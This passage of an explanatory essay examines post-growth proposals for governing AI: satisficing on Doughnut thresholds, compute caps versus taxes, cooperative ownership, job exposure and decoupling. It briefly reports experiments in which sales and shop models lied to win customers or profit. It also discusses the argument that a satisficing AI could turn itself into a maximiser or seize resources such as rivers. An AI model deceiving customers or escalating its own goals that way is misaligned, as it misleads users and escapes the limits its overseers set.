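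O'Neill and colleagues draw their remedies from post-growth economics, a family of views, including degrowth, that reject rising GDP as the goal of wealthy countries. Supporters argue that a growing economy nearly always uses more energy and materials, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that wealthy economies are growing more slowly anyway. They generally do not ask poorer countries to shrink their economies. Pueyo also recommended degrowth, but O'Neill and colleagues work out policies for AI in more detail.

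### Evidence and analogy in the argument

The argument starts from nine "planetary boundaries", limits that environmental scientists have proposed on damage to things such as the climate, fresh water and land. Humanity has crossed seven of them, while billions of people still lack essentials. These facts show that the present economy serves many people badly, but not that growth caused the poverty.

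The next step in the argument, that AI would take on the economy's aim of growth, is mostly an analogy. Developers train models to predict text, satisfy users and solve problems, and companies then use the models to make money. No developer trains a model to raise GDP, though O'Neill and colleagues fear that developers would be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". The best evidence comes from El and Zou's sales experiment and Andon Labs' simulated shops, where models that had to win customers or make a profit sometimes lied. Each model worked for a single seller, and nobody has tested whether AI can pick up the aim of a whole economy. The fear that a superintelligence would use people as raw material for further growth is also an analogy, borrowed from Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

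Evidence about AI's overall effect on the environment is thin. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review that O'Neill helped write, covers 1,291 studies. Of those on the environment, 72% concentrate on energy use and CO₂ emissions, and only 11% consider wider effects, such as those of AI speeding up growth across the whole economy. More than 80% describe AI's environmental impact as positive, but most of them look at AI as a solution to a specific problem.

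### Choosing between two development plans

The American economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that a satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes, so its behaviour changes once it reaches that range. O'Neill and colleagues want governments and AI systems to satisfice on several thresholds at once, without letting success on one make up for failure on another.

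Suppose a government has to choose between two plans for a dry region.

| | Required | Factory plan | Clinic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | At least 100 | 160 | 110 |
| Health score | At least 75 | 70 | 80 |
| Water use | At most 100 | 130 | 90 |

A government that maximises output chooses the factory plan. A government that also values health and water may choose it too. If it adds output to health and subtracts half of the water use, the factory plan scores 165 and the clinic plan 145. A satisficer chooses the clinic plan because the factory plan fails on both health and water, and would do so even if the factories produced 1,000.

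If the maximiser gave water more weight by subtracting one and a half times the water use, the clinic plan would score 55 and the factory plan 35. But if the factories' output then rose from 160 to 190, the factory plan would score higher again.

Satisficing can't be used to choose between two plans when both meet the thresholds or when neither does. The second case is more serious because, according to the French economist Timothée Parrique in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, no country currently provides decent living standards without exceeding its share of the planetary boundaries. In the learning model in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a program whose target is too high never settles on a choice. A government that couldn't meet all its thresholds would have to decide which to miss first, which is the kind of trade-off that satisficing was supposed to avoid.

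O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the British economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, in areas such as health, education and employment. Its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries, and an economy should stay between the two rings. In a hypothetical example, AI improves health, education, connectivity and access to energy, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. Better farming reduces pollution and the loss of wild land, but data centres use more water and warm the climate. GDP might rise despite these losses, but the Doughnut would show each one separately. The Doughnut could also give a more precise meaning to "Earth alignment", the principle that AI should help keep the planet stable, which Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*.

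### Would a satisficing AI be safe?

An AI system designed to make only enough paperclips might still have reason to turn the earth into more of them, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose the system's goal is an expected total of at least nine paperclips. Any way of reaching that total would meet the goal, and an easy way might be for the system to turn itself into a maximiser, which would make at least that many.

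A reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with the same target, who is on a game show. She gets eight paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and can expect nine, so Sally has to become a maximiser to reach her target.

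Another reader pointed out that a system with several targets has less reason to build a maximiser. In the development example, a machine that maximised output would break the water limit, which the system has to respect. The reply was that several targets can be combined into one score, such as the smallest margin by which a plan passes. The clinic plan passes by 10 on output, 5 on health and 10 on water, so it scores 5. A machine that maximised that score would be far less dangerous than one that maximised output, but it might still seize every river to make sure it met the water limit. It would also ignore anything missing from the list of targets. The reader expected this problem to shrink as the list grew, since it is hard to satisfy hundreds of human needs while ruining the rest.

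*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning program that lets engineers keep several targets separate. The user specifies a set of acceptable results, such as ten apples or oranges in any mix for at most €1 each. At every step, the program picks an action that keeps an acceptable result within reach. Several actions usually qualify, so it can favour the more cautious ones.

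The program's guarantee applies only to averages. A plan with an equal chance of using 50 or 150 units of water meets a limit of 100 on average, but the region runs short half the time. The program also needs an accurate model of its surroundings, which nobody has for a national economy. Satisficing can therefore make an AI system less extreme, but it is not enough to make the system safe.

### Caps on energy and taxes on damage

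A cap on resources would limit the damage whatever goals AI systems had, provided that governments could enforce it. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that greater efficiency will not be enough. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing with only about 6% more electricity. Efficiency kept up because demand for each new service eventually levelled off, partly due to people's limited attention. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps, improve with more computing power, so companies can use every saving to run more reasoning. This is a good reason to expect a large rebound effect, though customers will at some point stop paying for slightly better answers.

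Wiesner and colleagues describe two remedies. A government could cap data centres' electricity use, or give people and institutions "compute budgets". Or it could introduce a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever causes damage pay for it.

A cap on electricity use and a tax on it work differently when technology improves. Suppose data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year and then become twice as efficient. Under a cap of 1,000 terawatt-hours, they can do twice as much work but cannot use more electricity. Under a tax of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each task halves. If companies then run three times as many tasks, electricity use rises to 1,500 terawatt-hours, and the government has to raise the tax to reduce electricity use.

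A cap also protects people from very rich buyers better than a fixed tax does. If machines' income grew as fast as in Korinek's land example, they could easily pay almost any fixed tax, but a cap on the land they occupied would still limit how much they could take, much like his human reservation.

A simple cap on electricity does not distinguish a data centre running on solar power from one running on gas, or cancer research from advertising. Wiesner and colleagues suggest restricting the most intensive computing to uses with clear social value and limiting uses such as holiday planning and entertainment. Officials would then have to decide which uses qualified, and companies would lobby them. If only one country had a cap, companies could build their data centres elsewhere.

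### Nonprofits, cooperatives and tools

O'Neill and colleagues want the leading AI laboratories to become collectively owned nonprofits with a social purpose. Alternatively, governments could run AI development, perhaps through an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. They also expect cooperatives to lose fewer jobs to automation, presumably because workers who own a company are unlikely to vote to replace themselves.

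*Growth hegemony and post-growth futures* (Albert, 2024) notes that cooperatives can spend their revenue on wages and shorter hours instead of expansion. That suits a post-growth economy, but in a competitive economy, cooperatives may be outgrown by companies that reinvest more. Nonprofits can also struggle to raise money, as OpenAI did. New forms of ownership would have a better chance if every company faced the same cap, because slow-growing companies would not fall as far behind.

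Another proposal is to favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over AI agents that make decisions for people. O'Neill and colleagues take the idea from the Austrian writer Ivan Illich, who contrasted tools that make people more independent with tools that people come to depend on. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins while scientists decide what to do with the predictions.

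Tool AI would keep people involved in decisions, so institutions would still need people. But competition favours companies that do not wait for people to decide, so most would probably choose agents unless the law stopped them. Tools can also contribute a lot to growth, for example by showing a mining company where to dig.

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious use for AI. AGI might overcome Hayek's objection to central planning by processing as much information as markets do. It could then suggest ways to distribute goods by need instead of by price, and citizens would vote on the options. Whoever chose which options citizens saw would have enormous influence.

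### Which jobs AI threatens

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to do dangerous and repetitive tasks and leave people the work they enjoy. To find out which jobs AI threatens, they scored 417 occupations by averaging the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who found it meaningful, using a survey of 2.7 million people between 2013 and 2015. They then compared these scores with two estimates of how exposed each job was to automation.

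| Estimate of exposure | Expected score with no exposure | Expected score with full exposure | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70% | 53% | 27% |
| 2023 | 60% | 64% | 1% |

In the 2013 estimate, computers mainly threatened jobs that people disliked. In the 2023 estimate, exposure to AI was almost unrelated to how much people liked their work, and teachers, therapists and senior executives were among those exposed.

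The comparison is reasonable evidence against the hope that AI will take only the jobs nobody wants, but it does not show that these people will lose their jobs. In the 2023 estimate, a task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took, which might help a teacher as easily as replace one. The 2013 estimate measured the chance that computers could take over the whole job, so part of the change comes from the different definitions.

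To replace lost work, O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a universal basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. Under the guarantee, a government would use the gains from AI to pay for jobs in fields such as teaching, mental health and environmental restoration. However, O'Neill and colleagues describe how retired people find purpose in learning, nature and their communities, which suggests that people can have a purpose without paid work.

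A job guarantee would give people an income and keep their skills in use. But it would not restore much of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, because the government would pay for the work out of AI revenue and might save money if, for example, people restoring wetlands went on strike.

### Can an economy grow without doing more damage?

Many economists think wealthy countries can keep growing while doing less damage, which they call decoupling. If output grows by 2% a year, the damage per unit of output has to fall by about 2% a year just to keep total damage constant. Forecasts of growth from AI vary widely. At 30% a year, the highest forecast that O'Neill and colleagues include, damage per unit would have to fall by 23% a year.

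Supporters of decoupling often cite Romania, which cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 75% between 1990 and 2023. Parrique, in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, replies that much of this fall followed the collapse of communism and its industries. If goods made abroad for Romanians are included, emissions per person rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 in 2023. Romania's material use, measured in a similar way, grew by 88% between 1992 and 2021.

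Jonathan Aldred, the Cambridge economist whom Parrique was answering, points out that GDP measures the value of what people buy, which need not rise and fall with the amount of material in it. An economy could use less steel and more nursing without shrinking. Parrique doubts that this would be enough. He and a co-author calculated that carbon efficiency would have to improve two to four times as fast as before for the European Union to grow by 2% a year and still meet its 2030 climate target. With no such improvement, GDP would have to shrink by about 2% a year.

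Parrique considers the second path technically simple but admits that it is socially unacceptable at present. His evidence shows that decoupling has been too slow, particularly for materials, but it cannot show that faster decoupling is impossible. It also does not follow that governments should aim for lower GDP, since they could cap environmental damage and let GDP rise or fall.

### Sharing an economy that does not grow

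The economist Wim Naudé accepts much of this evidence but thinks degrowth would make matters worse. His paper *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (2023) argues that Western countries have been drifting towards a no-growth economy since the 1970s and that people dislike the result. When the economy stops growing, one group can gain only if another loses. For example, if a poor group receives 20 of an economy's 100 units of income, its income can rise to 22 without anyone else losing income only if the economy grows to at least 102.

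As evidence, Naudé notes that new firms' share of all American firms halved between 1978 and 2011, and that public trust in the US government fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019. Slow growth may have contributed to both declines, but so may other things, including the Vietnam War and Watergate for trust. Western economies also kept growing for most of this period. Japan is a closer test because its GDP has barely grown since the 1990s, and Albert describes it as relatively stable and prosperous. But Japan's governments were trying to restore growth, so its experience does not show how people would react to a government that gave up on growth.

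The zero-sum argument is also weaker for land, because people already compete for a fixed supply of it, and in Korinek's model growth can make that competition worse.

Naudé is also concerned that a no-growth economy would produce too few inventions to solve its environmental problems. He cites an estimate that American research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. AI could reverse that decline, but a strict cap on computing would reduce how much it could help.

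Others doubt that voters would ever agree to degrowth. Terzi (2024) argues that degrowth depends on a moral awakening, which is unlikely because the major religions have preached simple living for centuries with little effect on consumption. Caps and taxes do not require people to want less, but politicians who propose them still have to win elections. Parrique cannot think of many places where a candidate could win by promising degrowth.

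### Would countries that hold back lose to those that do not?

A country that gave up growth could also become weaker than its rivals. Suppose two countries have equally large economies and each spends 2% of GDP on its armed forces. If the first grows by 3% a year and the second does not grow, after 25 years the second has to spend 4.2% of its GDP to match the first. If AI raised the first country's growth to 18% a year, the second would have to spend more than 10% after ten years.

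Albert thinks this rivalry is one of the reasons governments pursue growth. GDP became important in the mid-twentieth century at least partly because capitalist and communist countries were competing. He expects the war in Ukraine to strengthen the case for growth in Europe, and he quotes Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, who considers growth of 5% to 6% a year essential to China's military plans. Lazard (2023) warns in *Degrowth Needs a Strong Geopolitical and Geo-economic Proposition* that the degrowth movement has no adequate answer to the economic influence of China and Russia.

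Supporters reply that a smaller economy can be safer in some ways. The Green European Foundation argues that without growth, the European Union could more easily reduce its dependence on imported energy and materials. That would help in a blockade but would not make up for having far fewer weapons or much less computing power than an enemy.

Even if every country stopped pursuing growth, governments might still race to build AI for their armed forces. O'Neill and colleagues expect a post-growth economy to slow the race between companies, but they propose less to slow the race between states. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks letting a start-up build superintelligence is as absurd as letting Uber build the atomic bomb would have been. Governments built the bomb without a profit motive, then raced to build tens of thousands more. An international laboratory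 could help, but only if the main rivals joined it and did not withhold their best work.

Some American politicians want to stop the most advanced AI without changing the rest of the economy. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

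### Taxing damage and spreading ownership

Governments could address many of the same problems while welcoming growth. The British economist Daniel Susskind recommends a carbon tax, which he thinks could steer inventors towards cleaner technology. Parrique objects that carbon is only one of many environmental problems. This is a fair criticism of a carbon tax alone, but governments can also tax water use and other kinds of pollution.

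Wider ownership and a tax on damage solve different problems. Suppose a data centre makes a profit of $100 million a year and does $30 million of damage to the surrounding air and water. A tax equal to the damage would lead the company to spend $10 million on equipment that cuts the damage to $5 million. The company would then keep $85 million, and nearby residents would get cleaner air and water but only $5 million in tax revenue. If the residents owned the company and there were no tax, they would receive $100 million in dividends, but the damage would continue unless they voted to reduce it. With both policies, they would receive $90 million in dividends and tax revenue, and the damage would fall by five sixths.

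Neither the tax nor wider ownership needs a new economic system, and governments have experience with both. But the tax would have to rise as AI companies grew richer, and wider ownership would protect people only as long as they kept their shares. Governments could also add a cap for the few resources that people cannot do without, such as drinking water, while the rest of the economy kept growing.
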